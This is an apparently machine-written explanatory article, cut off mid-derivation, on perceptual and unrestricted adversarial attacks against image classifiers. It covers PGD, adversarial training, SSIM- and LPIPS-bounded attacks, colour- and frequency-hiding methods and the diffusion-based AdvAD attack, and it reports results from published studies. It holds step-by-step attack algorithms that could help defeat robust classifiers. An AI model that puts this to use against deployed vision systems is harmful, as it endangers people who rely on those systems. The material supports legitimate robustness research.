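# Perceptual and unrestricted adversarial examples, and how well they work against robust image classifiers

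## Adversarial examples, norm bounds and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label, such as "panda" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still label it correctly. Researchers have studied adversarial examples since about 2013, partly because cars and face-recognition systems use classifiers. The errors also suggest that a network can score very well on ordinary photographs without relying on the features that people use.

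Most research on adversarial examples limits how much an attacker may change each pixel of an image. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on images altered within that limit. Perceptual and unrestricted adversarial examples replace or supplement the limit with a measure of how similar two images look, an edit that seems natural (such as changing the colour of a wall), or a model that generates images. How much the attacker gains depends on what the pixel limit allows and which changes the defence covers.

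### The attack as an optimisation problem

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Write x for that list, y for the correct label and δ for the change that the attacker adds. A norm condenses δ into a single size. Two norms dominate the literature:

l_2(δ) = √(δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_n²)

l_infinity(δ) = the largest |δ_i|

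The l_2 norm is straight-line distance. The l_infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. All the images within a budget ε of the original form the norm ball around it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a constrained maximisation. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that ordinary training drives down; it is high when a network with parameters θ gives the correct label little probability. The attacker wants it high:

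maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with norm at most ε

The usual way to do this is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at the original or at a random point near it and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each number whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Every number then moves a small step α in the harmful direction. If the result has left the norm ball, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point inside, and repeats:

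x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign ∇L(θ, x′, y) )

Here x′ is the current image, and Π moves the result of each step back within the norm bound. For the l_infinity norm, Π clips each number to within ε of its original value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' strongest PGD attack took 20 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

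PGD needs gradients, which an attacker may not have. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model, the classifier under attack, and computes its gradients directly. In a transfer attack, he runs PGD on another network, the surrogate, and hopes the result also fools the victim. In a query attack, he submits images to the victim and uses only its outputs. A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make and what he knows about the model. That knowledge matters a good deal. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven steps of white-box PGD, but only to 64.2% when the same seven steps were run on a separately trained copy. With an ordinary version, not trained to resist attacks, as the surrogate, accuracy was 86.0%, close to that on unaltered images.

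Those percentages are robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Papers on attacks more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. The two add up to 100% only if the success rate includes images that the model misclassified before the attack.

### Adversarial training and what it covers

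Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images the trainer runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the altered images their correct labels. As a formula:

minimise over θ the average, over pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, in practice a norm ball. The inner maximum is the attack described above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues favour this min-max form because it gives a guarantee. If the loss is small for every δ in S, no allowed attack succeeds. But PGD only estimates the inner maximum. To test the estimate, they restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around individual images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that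 an attacker who relies on gradients will not find a change in S with a much higher loss.

The guarantee does not cover changes outside the ball. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks hardened against l_infinity changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested an l_infinity-trained network on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network classified only 0.5% of the images correctly under all five kinds of attack they tried, which included recolouring and warping. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without specifying the attack and its budget. Mądry and colleagues said they wanted S to capture perceptual similarity, but they took the l_infinity ball as a natural starting point and left better choices to later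 research.

### Why pixel distance is a poor stand-in for what people see

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that a norm ball does not accurately represent visual similarity, because it can exclude images that look like the original and include images that don't.

Brightening a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 16/255, ignoring the few values already near white, changes each of its 150,528 numbers by about 0.063. The l_2 distance is 0.063 times the square root of 150,528, or about 24.3. The picture looks almost the same, but the largest single change is twice what an 8/255 bound allows, and nothing inside the 8/255 ball is further than 12.2 from the original in l_2. The ball therefore excludes the brighter picture, though that doesn't imply the picture would fool a classifier. Rotation gives more extreme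 numbers. For two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images, Sharif and colleagues report l_2 distances of at least 15.83, where the largest possible is 55.43, and at least one value in each image changed by 87% of the full range.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, had 42 people step through increasingly strong changes to three photographs and stop as soon as they noticed a difference. On a photograph of a panda, the median participant noticed a shift of the whole image at about 9.5/255. This shift moved dark values up and light values down, towards mid-grey, so it is not quite the same as the brightening above. Still, a viewer would probably notice the 16/255 brightening when flipping between the original and the copy, though someone who sees only the copy has nothing to compare it with.

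The same experiment also tests whether the norms match perception. If a norm did, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same distance from the original. On a photograph of a macaw, people noticed PGD noise at a median l_2 distance of 1,049 (on the 0-to-255 scale) and the whole-image shift only at 4,402. To test all pixel norms at once, Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. At equal strength, the two patterns have the same size under any pixel norm, but the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at strength 37 and the scattered one at 62.

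An l_infinity change of the same size, 16/255, can also alter what an image appears to show. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites one that gives a photograph of a cat the look of a shower-curtain print, whereas random noise of the same magnitude carries no meaning. In the paper's own example, an l_2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. That norm is smaller than the 24.3 of the harmless brightening, but l_2 distances grow with image size, so the two numbers are directly comparable only for images of equal size.

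Sharif and colleagues tested how well people could label two sets of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, all at an l_2 distance of exactly 6 from their originals. One set started from images with a high SSIM (a similarity score based on local brightness, contrast and structure) and the other from images with a low SSIM. People labelled 89% of the high-SSIM set correctly and 57% of the low-SSIM set. With an l_infinity budget of 0.1, the figures were 79% and 36%. The study shows that two changes of equal norm can look very different to people. It does not show that an 8/255 ball around a full-size photograph contains many images that would confuse people, because CIFAR-10 images are thumbnails and 0.1 is about three times 8/255.

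Tramèr and colleagues argue that this mismatch leaves a defender without a good choice of ε. If ε is small, the network may still fail on harmless changes outside the ball, and if ε is large, the network learns to ignore changes that matter. They demonstrated the second problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with a proven accuracy of 87% against any l_infinity change up to 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, within that limit, to look like other digits. The network agreed with human judges on 12% of them. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even on images that people now read as a different digit.

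A better distance helps only up to a point. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Any perceptual distance in use is therefore an approximation, and it matters how often it errs and in which direction.

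### Adversarial examples without a norm

In 2018 two groups dropped the norm bound and both called the resulting examples "unrestricted adversarial examples". Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image x for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label people give and f(x) is the classifier's. The image need not be a modified version of an existing one. Their motivating example is a stop sign. An attacker could put stickers on an existing sign or manufacture a new one with a different font or size, and the threat is the same as long as drivers read it as a stop sign. Norm-bounded examples are a subset of this class. Without the bound, researchers can no longer assume that a tiny change has preserved the label, so they have to ask people about each image.

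*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles, a task made as easy as possible. Defenders submit a classifier that may also abstain. Attackers receive its code and weights and may submit any picture. They win if all the human judges agree that the picture unambiguously shows one of the two and the classifier confidently gives the other label. A single such error breaks the defence, and the main prize goes to the first defence that survives 90 days. Classifiers must also reach 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images, so that they cannot win simply by abstaining.

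A later contest, the subject of a report by Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, took the idea to ImageNet. From the two contests Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing attacks on human viewers, collected the informal properties that people attach to the term and turned them into a definition. It presupposes an original photograph that the classifier labels correctly and a transformation that no pixel norm characterises. The altered image then has to meet three conditions:

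- People's most common label for it is the same as for the original.
- The classifier's label differs from that human label.
- People's average rating of how modified it looks stays within a tolerance of the average for originals. Fazlija and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.2 on their rating scale.

The classifier must label the original image correctly, because otherwise an attacker could return an unchanged photograph that the classifier already got wrong and count it as a success.

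The condition on ratings narrows the concept. Neither Song and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues require the attacker to hide anything, so a bicycle with a garish sticker on it counts if people still call it a bicycle. The 2025 definition excludes that bicycle. It also excludes images made from scratch, which have no original and which Fazlija and colleagues leave out for simplicity. Their standard is more lenient than that of Sen and colleagues in one respect, because the altered picture has to pass as unmodified on its own, not next to the original. The brightened photograph might well pass. In the broad sense, an unrestricted adversarial example is an adversarial image that no pixel norm limits and whose class a person still recognises, and whether anyone notices the alteration is a separate thing to measure.

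### Three families of attack

Fazlija and colleagues rightly complain that this literature uses terms loosely. Attacks that all aim to look natural can place quite different limits on the attacker, and those limits determine whether adversarial training is relevant to them.

Some attacks stay inside the norm ball but choose images there that are harder to notice. The l_infinity attack of Sharif and colleagues, for example, adjusts the image slightly after each PGD step to raise its SSIM. The resulting image is still in the ball, so a defender who trained with the same norm and an equal or larger bound has trained against that region.

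Other attacks replace the norm with a perceptual distance. Laidlaw and colleagues require d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images. This changes the shape of the allowed set, which can include images far outside any pixel ball the defender trained on. "Perceptual attack" commonly refers to both these attacks and tuned norm-bounded ones, so the term alone doesn't indicate whether an attack has a pixel bound.

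A last family of attacks has no distance bound. Only the type of edit, or the range of a generative model, limits the attacker. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that change colour and texture, and includes a user study in which a score of 0.5 means that people prefer the altered picture as often as the real one. The score for ordinary pixel noise fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when its average l_infinity size was raised to about 0.34 to match the other attacks. The corresponding declines for colour (0.476 to 0.437) and texture (0.433 to 0.406) were not statistically significant. Large pixel changes therefore need not look bad if they follow the structure of the picture.

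The boundary of this family is slightly unclear, because several recent attacks do set a norm budget, but on the latent, the compressed representation from which a generative model produces the image. Fazlija and colleagues count these attacks as unrestricted because keeping the change in the latent small does not limit how much the pixels can change.

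## Attacks that use a measure of visual similarity

An attack adjusts an image dozens or hundreds of times, so a person can't check each change for visibility. The attacker needs a formula that estimates it. A formula with a gradient helps because the attacker can then compute which pixel changes would make the image look more like the original.

### SSIM, LPIPS and FID

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give this form for greyscale images x and y:

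SSIM(x, y) = [ (2 μ_x μ_y + C_1) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C_1) ] · [ (2 cov_xy + C_2) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C_2) ]

Here μ is an image's mean pixel value and σ its standard deviation. The covariance, cov_xy, is high when the two images are light and dark in the same places. C_1 and C_2 are small constants (0.01² and 0.03² for pixels on a 0-to-1 scale) that keep the fractions stable in dark or flat images. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. Identical images score 1. For colour images, Hameed and György average the scores of the three channels. They calculate the means and standard deviations over the whole image, whereas SSIM programs usually calculate SSIM in small windows and average the results.

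Suppose random noise moves every pixel up or down by 8/255. In a window of foliage with a standard deviation of 0.2, the second factor of SSIM falls only to 0.99. In a window of nearly flat sky with a standard deviation of 0.02, it falls to 0.63. The noise has the same size under every pixel norm in both windows, but people see it much more easily against the sky, and the lower SSIM there reflects this.

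LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes the two images. Each layer of an image network outputs a grid of positions, with a list of numbers, the activations, at each position. The calculation scales every list to length 1 and divides each layer's activations by √(w·h), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that large layers do not dominate. Joining all the layers' activations gives one long vector, φ(x). The distance is then

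d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖_2

The original version of LPIPS also weights the activations to fit human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights because Zhang and colleagues had found that the distance tracks human vision well without them. An LPIPS value means little unless the reader knows which network computed it, because distances from AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, tend to be about twice those from the newer ResNet-50.

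FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images rather than two images. It runs every image through the classifier Inception-v3, summarises each set by the mean and covariance of the resulting features, and measures the distance between the summaries. If an attack leaves a similar grain on all its images, FID will probably rise. But FID doesn't measure whether a particular image still resembles its original. Pairing the adversarial images with the wrong originals would leave FID unchanged, and one ruined image among thousands would barely change it. Adversarial changes can also disturb Inception-v3 itself, so FID can rise without any visible cause.

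### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues define an ideal distance d*, which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold ε* below which people cannot tell the images apart. Their perceptual threat model allows every change below this threshold, while the unrestricted setting also allows visible changes. Nobody can compute d*, so they use LPIPS as the distance d instead. They call the resulting model, with the bound d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the neural perceptual threat model.

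The network that computes d may be the victim itself or a separate one. If it is the victim, the same ε allows different changes for different victims, which makes comparisons difficult. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use a fixed AlexNet for their main tests.

Both attacks maximise a margin, which is the attacked classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one. An attack succeeds when the margin is positive.

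### Perceptual PGD

Ordinary PGD can easily calculate the best small step under the norm and the nearest point inside the ball. Both calculations are hard with LPIPS because a neural network computes the distance, so Perceptual PGD approximates them.

For the step, it treats φ as linear close to the current image. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels, and g the gradient of the margin. A small change δ then moves φ by about Jδ and raises the margin by about g·δ. The best step of LPIPS length η solves

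maximise g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖_2 ≤ η

Lagrange multipliers give the solution exactly:

δ = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹ g / √( gᵀ (JᵀJ)⁻¹ g )

Plain gradient ascent would move along g. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ turns the step towards changes that have little effect on LPIPS. If two independent changes raise the margin equally fast, but one changes LPIPS a tenth as fast as the other, the step contains a hundred times as much of that one.

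For a 224-by-224 colour image, JᵀJ is a 150,528-by-150,528 matrix, which is impractical to invert. Laidlaw and colleagues instead run five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the solution from products of the matrix with vectors. Each product takes only a couple of passes through the LPIPS network.

If the step takes the image past ε, the attack projects it back with Newton's method. It treats the distance as linear again, moves the image far enough down the distance's gradient to remove the excess, and repeats until the image is inside the bound, usually two or three times. A simpler projection, which moves the image in a straight line towards the original, made the attack weaker against a network trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks (perceptual adversarial training). The network's accuracy under Perceptual PGD was 45.2% with the straight-line projection and 28.7%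 with Newton's method.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) lets the image leave the bound during the search and charges it for doing so:

maximise margin(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

Inside the bound the penalty is zero. Outside, it grows in proportion to the excess distance, at a rate set by the weight λ. If λ is too low, the attack ends outside the bound; if it is too high, the penalty overwhelms the attempt to fool the classifier. The attack therefore searches for a suitable value:

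1. Start at the original plus a little random noise, with λ = 0.01.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression and step along it. The step has a set length in LPIPS, which shrinks from ε to ε/10 over the run. To convert that length into pixels, the attack makes a small trial move and measures how much LPIPS changes.
3. After 40 such steps, check the distance. If it exceeds ε, multiply λ by ten.
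4. Run the search again, for five rounds in all, so that λ can reach 100.
5. If the final image is still outside the bound, project it back.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran both attacks, with an LPIPS bound of 0.5, on networks adversarially trained with a pixel norm. For comparison, the table also gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, in the norm used to train that network. The budgets were 8/255 (l_infinity) and 1 (l_2) on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (l_infinity) and about 4.7 (l_2) on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All figures in the table are percentages of images classified correctly.

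| Data and training norm | Unaltered | AutoAttack, same norm | Perceptual PGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 85.0 | 47.8 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-100, l_infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, l_2 | 75.3 | 41.0 | 22.0 | 0.5 |

Norm-based training gives almost no protection against LPA at this bound. The l_2-trained ImageNet network kept 22% accuracy against Perceptual PGD, so testing with that attack alone would have suggested some protection. LPA is probably stronger partly because it can pass through images outside the bound while searching for an adversarial one inside it, whereas Perceptual PGD pulls the image back within the bound after every step.

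### How visible the LPIPS attacks were

These results would matter much less if changes at an LPIPS distance of 0.5 were obvious to everyone. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each pair, a participant saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs "different", which gives a baseline for errors from guessing and carelessness.

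At the bound of 0.5, participants said the two images differed in 27% of the LPA pairs. They said the same of 11% of pairs for l_infinity attacks at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255, the usual bound on CIFAR-10.

In the study, LPA also succeeded more often than the l_infinity attack when their changes were about equally visible, so visibility alone does not explain its higher success. With its bound cut to 0.25, LPA fooled a network trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks on 76.5% of images, and people called its image pairs different 14% of the time. The l_infinity attack at 4/255 fooled a network trained on l_infinity attacks on 44.3% of images, and people called its pairs different 11% of the time.

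The mean LPIPS for each attack and strength correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with the share of pairs that people called different. The l_2 norm did worse than even an LPIPS computed with an untrained network. Because the correlation is between averages, it implies that attacks with a higher mean LPIPS tend to be easier to notice, but it is much weaker evidence that LPIPS can rank two individual pictures.

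### An attack constrained by SSIM

Hameed and György use SSIM in place of the norm. Their attack looks for a change δ that solves

minimise ℓ(x + δ) subject to SSIM(x, x + δ) ≥ ζ

where ℓ is the victim's score for the right label minus its highest score for a wrong one, cut off at zero once the victim errs. SSIM as a whole is awkward to optimise, so they put a separate lower limit on each of its two factors, which are better behaved. Each constraint gets a multiplier that rises while the image violates it. Gradient descent adjusts δ while the multipliers change alongside. The constraint is soft, and a finished image may fall short of the limits.

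They first attacked an MNIST network trained on PGD examples with an l_infinity budget of 0.3. PGD with the same budget fooled the network on 7% of test images, while the SSIM attack fooled it on almost all of them. The SSIM attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time when counting only images with an SSIM of at least 0.8. It can produce images far outside the norm ball. In one example, from a variant that starts with the output of another attack, a pixel changes by 0.99 of the full range, and the digit is still easy to read.

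Hameed and György attacked three robust CIFAR-10 networks: Mądry and colleagues' network, one trained with a version of the same method that needs less computation, and one trained with feature scattering, which generates its training images by disturbing the network's internal features. Twenty steps of PGD at 8/255, with whichever of two loss functions worked better, reduced their accuracy to about 46%, 47% and 60%, respectively. The SSIM attack fooled all three networks on every image when they imposed no minimum SSIM on the resulting images.

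The similarity of the successful images is more informative than a 100% success rate with no minimum similarity, since an attacker with no limits could paint another object. Against feature scattering, only 0.65% of the SSIM attack's successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, roughly the level at which Hameed and György found CIFAR-10 classes still recognisable. The share was 4.5% for the elastic net attack, which minimises a mixture of the l_2 norm and the sum of absolute pixel changes. When an SSIM of at least 0.9 was required, the SSIM attack's success rate was up to 20 percentage points higher than that of the elastic net attack.

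Hameed and György inspected their images and found that even those with an SSIM of 0.95 or more had changes that were "not truly imperceptible". Their results are good evidence that norm-trained networks fail on images whose class people can still recognise, but weaker evidence that they fail when the changes are imperceptible, particularly as the study included no panel of viewers.

SSIM can also filter the results of existing attacks. When Hameed and György raised the PGD budget to 20/255, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell to about 14%. On the lower-compute version of that network, however, some of the aeroplanes and deer now looked like frogs, dogs or birds, so the changed labels were arguably correct. When they required an SSIM of at least 0.8, keeping the successful image with the highest SSIM from the 20 PGD steps, rather than the last image, raised the success rate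 by about 6 to 11 percentage points.

### Hiding changes in colour

Another approach directs the change towards parts of the image where people are less sensitive to it. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) demonstrates this with a plain green patch. Random noise of up to 15 steps is visible when added to the patch's green channel, but the same noise is invisible when added to its blue channel instead.

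Their attacks measure such differences with CIEDE2000, a standard colour-difference formula. For each pixel, with the usual settings,

ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R ]

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma (strength of colour) and hue. The weights S and the correction R, which accounts for the interaction between chroma and hue, come from large studies of human vision. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that a colour difference below 1 is imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one from 2 to 10 is visible at a glance.

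The objective is to find a misclassified image with the smallest l_2 norm of the colour distance ΔE over all pixels, with no limit on the pixel norm of the change. The first version, PerC-C&W, modifies the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which minimises a weighted sum of the l_2 change and a classification loss. Zhao and colleagues replace the l_2 change with the colour distance. Finding the right weight for every image is slow, so their second version, PerC-AL, alternates between the two aims. While the classifier still labels the image correctly, PerC-AL takes steps that raise the classification loss. Once the image is misclassified, it takes steps that lower the colour distance until the label is correct again. The image crosses the decision boundary many times, and the attack returns the misclassified version with the smallest colour distance.

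With the largest search budget, C&W and PerC-C&W both fooled an Inception-v3 without adversarial training on all 1,000 photographs tested. The average largest change to a pixel value rose from 8.5 steps with C&W to 15.6 with PerC-C&W, while the total colour distance fell from 114 to 68. Over the 89,401 pixels of a 299-by-299 image, those totals correspond to a typical ΔE of about 0.38 and 0.23. Both are below the threshold of 1, so any visible benefit must come from the places where C&W concentrates its changes. Zhao and colleagues say that the difference "may not be so great" when perturbations are small. They expect colour distance to matter most for attacks that make the classifier err with high confidence, which need larger changes. PerC-AL also lowers colour distance while making larger pixel changes, and it needs less computation than PerC-C&W.

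### Hiding changes in fine detail

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, hide changes in high frequencies, the edges and fine texture of an image. Their attack, SSAH, uses a wavelet transform to split a picture into a coarse part and three parts that hold the detail. Rebuilding the picture from the coarse part alone gives low(x), and the attack penalises

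D(x, x′) = ‖ low(x) − low(x′) ‖_1

where the l_1 norm is the sum of absolute changes. With the simple Haar wavelet that they use, low(x) is the picture with each 2-by-2 block of pixels replaced by its average. If an attacker raises two diagonally opposite pixels in a block and lowers the other two by the same amount, the penalty is zero, whatever the amount. The penalty therefore controls where a change goes but puts no ceiling on its size.

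SSAH also differs in how it fools the classifier. It ignores the labels and works on the victim's features, the vector just before the final layer. Let s_own be the cosine similarity between the features of the altered image and those of its original, and s_far its similarity to the least similar other image in the batch. The objective is

minimise max(0, α·s_own − β·s_far) + λ·D(x, x′)

The weights α and β shrink as each similarity approaches its goal, which avoids needless changes. Once the first term reaches zero, the attack works only on the penalty, reducing the coarse changes. This helps keep the perturbation small even though nothing caps it. On ImageNet, SSAH fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 98.0% of images with an FID of 3.90. The FID was 4.63 without the frequency penalty and 11.56 for PerC-AL, so most of the improvement over PerC-AL comes from attacking features rather than from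 hiding changes in high frequencies.

AdvDrop, by Duan and colleagues (2021), aims to cause a wrong label by removing frequency information from the image instead of adding a perturbation. This discards detail, somewhat as strong image compression does. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it fooled the same ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images. Its average l_2 change was about ten times that of C&W (14.95 against 1.51), yet its FID was slightly lower (11.28 against 12.14). Removing a lot of detail can evidently leave a set of photographs statistically ordinary, at least as measured with Inception-v3 features. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) both removes information about the original class and adds information from an image of the target class.

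Near-perfect success on ordinary networks is weak evidence that an attack will work on robust ones. Luo and colleagues also attacked two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with feature scattering and the other with TRADES, a widely used variant of standard adversarial training. They capped every attack at an l_infinity change of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

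| Attack | Feature scattering | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98 | 84.92 |
| PerC-AL | 89.80 | 84.70 |
| AdvDrop | 70.26 | 84.42 |
| C&W | 60.60 | 81.24 |
| SSAH | 60.43 | 78.68 |

SSAH does best in the table, but an ordinary attack with the same cap does at least as well. In Hameed and György's tests, PGD cut accuracy to 59.6% on a feature-scattering network with the same accuracy on unaltered images. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack to cut accuracy to 52.5% on a TRADES network with similar clean accuracy but a different architecture, compared with the 78.7% that SSAH left. The cap is rather unfair to PerC-AL, which is designed to make large pixel changes that look small. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, its largest changes averaged 0.18, or about 46/255. The table thus shows how these methods perform within the region on which robust networks train, where hiding the change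 did not make attacks more successful.

### When the score and the eye disagree

All of these attacks rely on the assumption that people won't see a change if it gets a good similarity score. But the score can overstate an invisible change or understate a visible one.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, studied the first error. They took 12,227 sets of images, each with a reference and two distorted copies. All human judges had agreed on which copy was closer to the reference. They then ran PGD on that copy to raise its measured distance from the reference until the metric rated the other copy as closer. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about four steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

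In the image sets where a metric had first agreed with people, PGD reversed the result of LPIPS with AlexNet 78% of the time, SSIM 54%, the plain l_2 distance 24%, and DISTS, another neural metric, 21%. Changing a single pixel reversed LPIPS in 82% of the sets and DISTS in 67%. Before the attack, LPIPS had agreed with people more often than l_2 had (92% against 80%), so a metric that closely matches human judgment on ordinary distortions can still fail on deliberate ones. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see, but did not show the altered images to a new panel.

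Because of this error, an LPIPS bound will exclude some images that nobody could tell from the original. This is mostly a nuisance for an attacker, but it matters more to a defender who trains within such a bound, because the training will miss those images. Researchers have since built R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS meant to resist such manipulation.

Ghildyal and Liu did not look for visible changes that a similarity measure rates as small, an error that would undermine a claim of invisibility. SSIM can make this error. Brightening a mid-grey picture by 16/255 leaves its contrast and structure unchanged, and SSIM gives it a score of about 0.99 out of 1. People would probably notice the change next to the original, judging by the panda photograph in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

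In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people called 9% of Perceptual PGD pairs different at an LPIPS bound of 0.5, compared with 27% of LPA pairs. At a bound of 1, the figures were 25% and 45%. Some of the gap could arise if Perceptual PGD's images tend to stop short of the bound. More likely, LPA searches harder for images that fool the classifier and so more often finds ones whose LPIPS distance understates how different they look. How visible the changes are at a given LPIPS bound therefore depends on the attack, so people have to look at the images from each new one.

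## AdvAD: small perturbations from a diffusion process without a network

*AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps its changes hard to see without the similarity measures or explicit penalties that the attacks above rely on. It uses the equations of a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, but leaves out the neural network that normally predicts the noise. The changes stay small because AdvAD spreads them over many tiny steps and makes smaller changes as the classifier's confidence in the right label falls.

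### The deterministic diffusion step

Training a diffusion model begins with adding noise to photographs. Write x_0 for a photograph and ε for a list of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a standard normal distribution. At noise level t the picture is

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

α_t falls from 1 at level 0, where the picture is clean, to nearly 0 at the last level T, where the picture is almost pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate a new image, the model starts with pure noise at level T and works back to level 0, predicting the noise at each level and removing some of it.

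Early diffusion models also mixed in fresh random noise at every backward step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network can generate images without it. In their deterministic version, DDIM, each step has two parts:

x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂_t ) / √α_t

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂_t

Here ε̂_t is the predicted noise. The first line removes all of it at once to estimate the final image. The second line adds the same noise back at a slightly lower level. No step after the start is random, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image.

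### An attack that already knows the noise

A generative model needs a network to estimate the noise in x_t. AdvAD starts from an existing photograph and adds the noise itself, so the noise is already known. If it uses this same ε at every DDIM step, each estimate x̂_0 is exactly the original photograph, and so is the final output. Li and colleagues therefore call the process non-parametric, meaning that it has no learned parameters. The only network involved is the victim model.

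The attack makes small changes to the noise along the way, so that the process ends at a slightly different picture:

1. Draw one noise sample ε and keep it for the whole run. Mix it with the photograph x at the highest level: x_T = √α_T · x + √(1 − α_T) · ε.
2. At each level, estimate the final image x̂_0 from the current noisy image.
3. Run the victim on this estimate. Let p be the probability that it gives the true class, and compute the gradient of log(1 − p), which shows how to change the image to make the true class less likely.
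4. Change the noise in the opposite direction to this gradient. DDIM subtracts the noise, so lowering a noise value raises the corresponding pixel value.
5. Project the changed noise back towards ε, so that no value differs from its starting value by more than a fixed cap.
6. Take the DDIM step with the changed noise and move on to the next level.

Giving the victim classifier the estimate x̂_0 instead of the noisy image x_t matters because classifiers are trained on clean photographs. At high noise levels x_t looks like static, and the classifier's gradient on it would provide little information about the final image.

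The choice of log(1 − p) explains why the guidance fades. Let m = log( p / (1 − p) ) be the log-odds of the true class. Differentiating gives

∇ log(1 − p) = −p · ∇m

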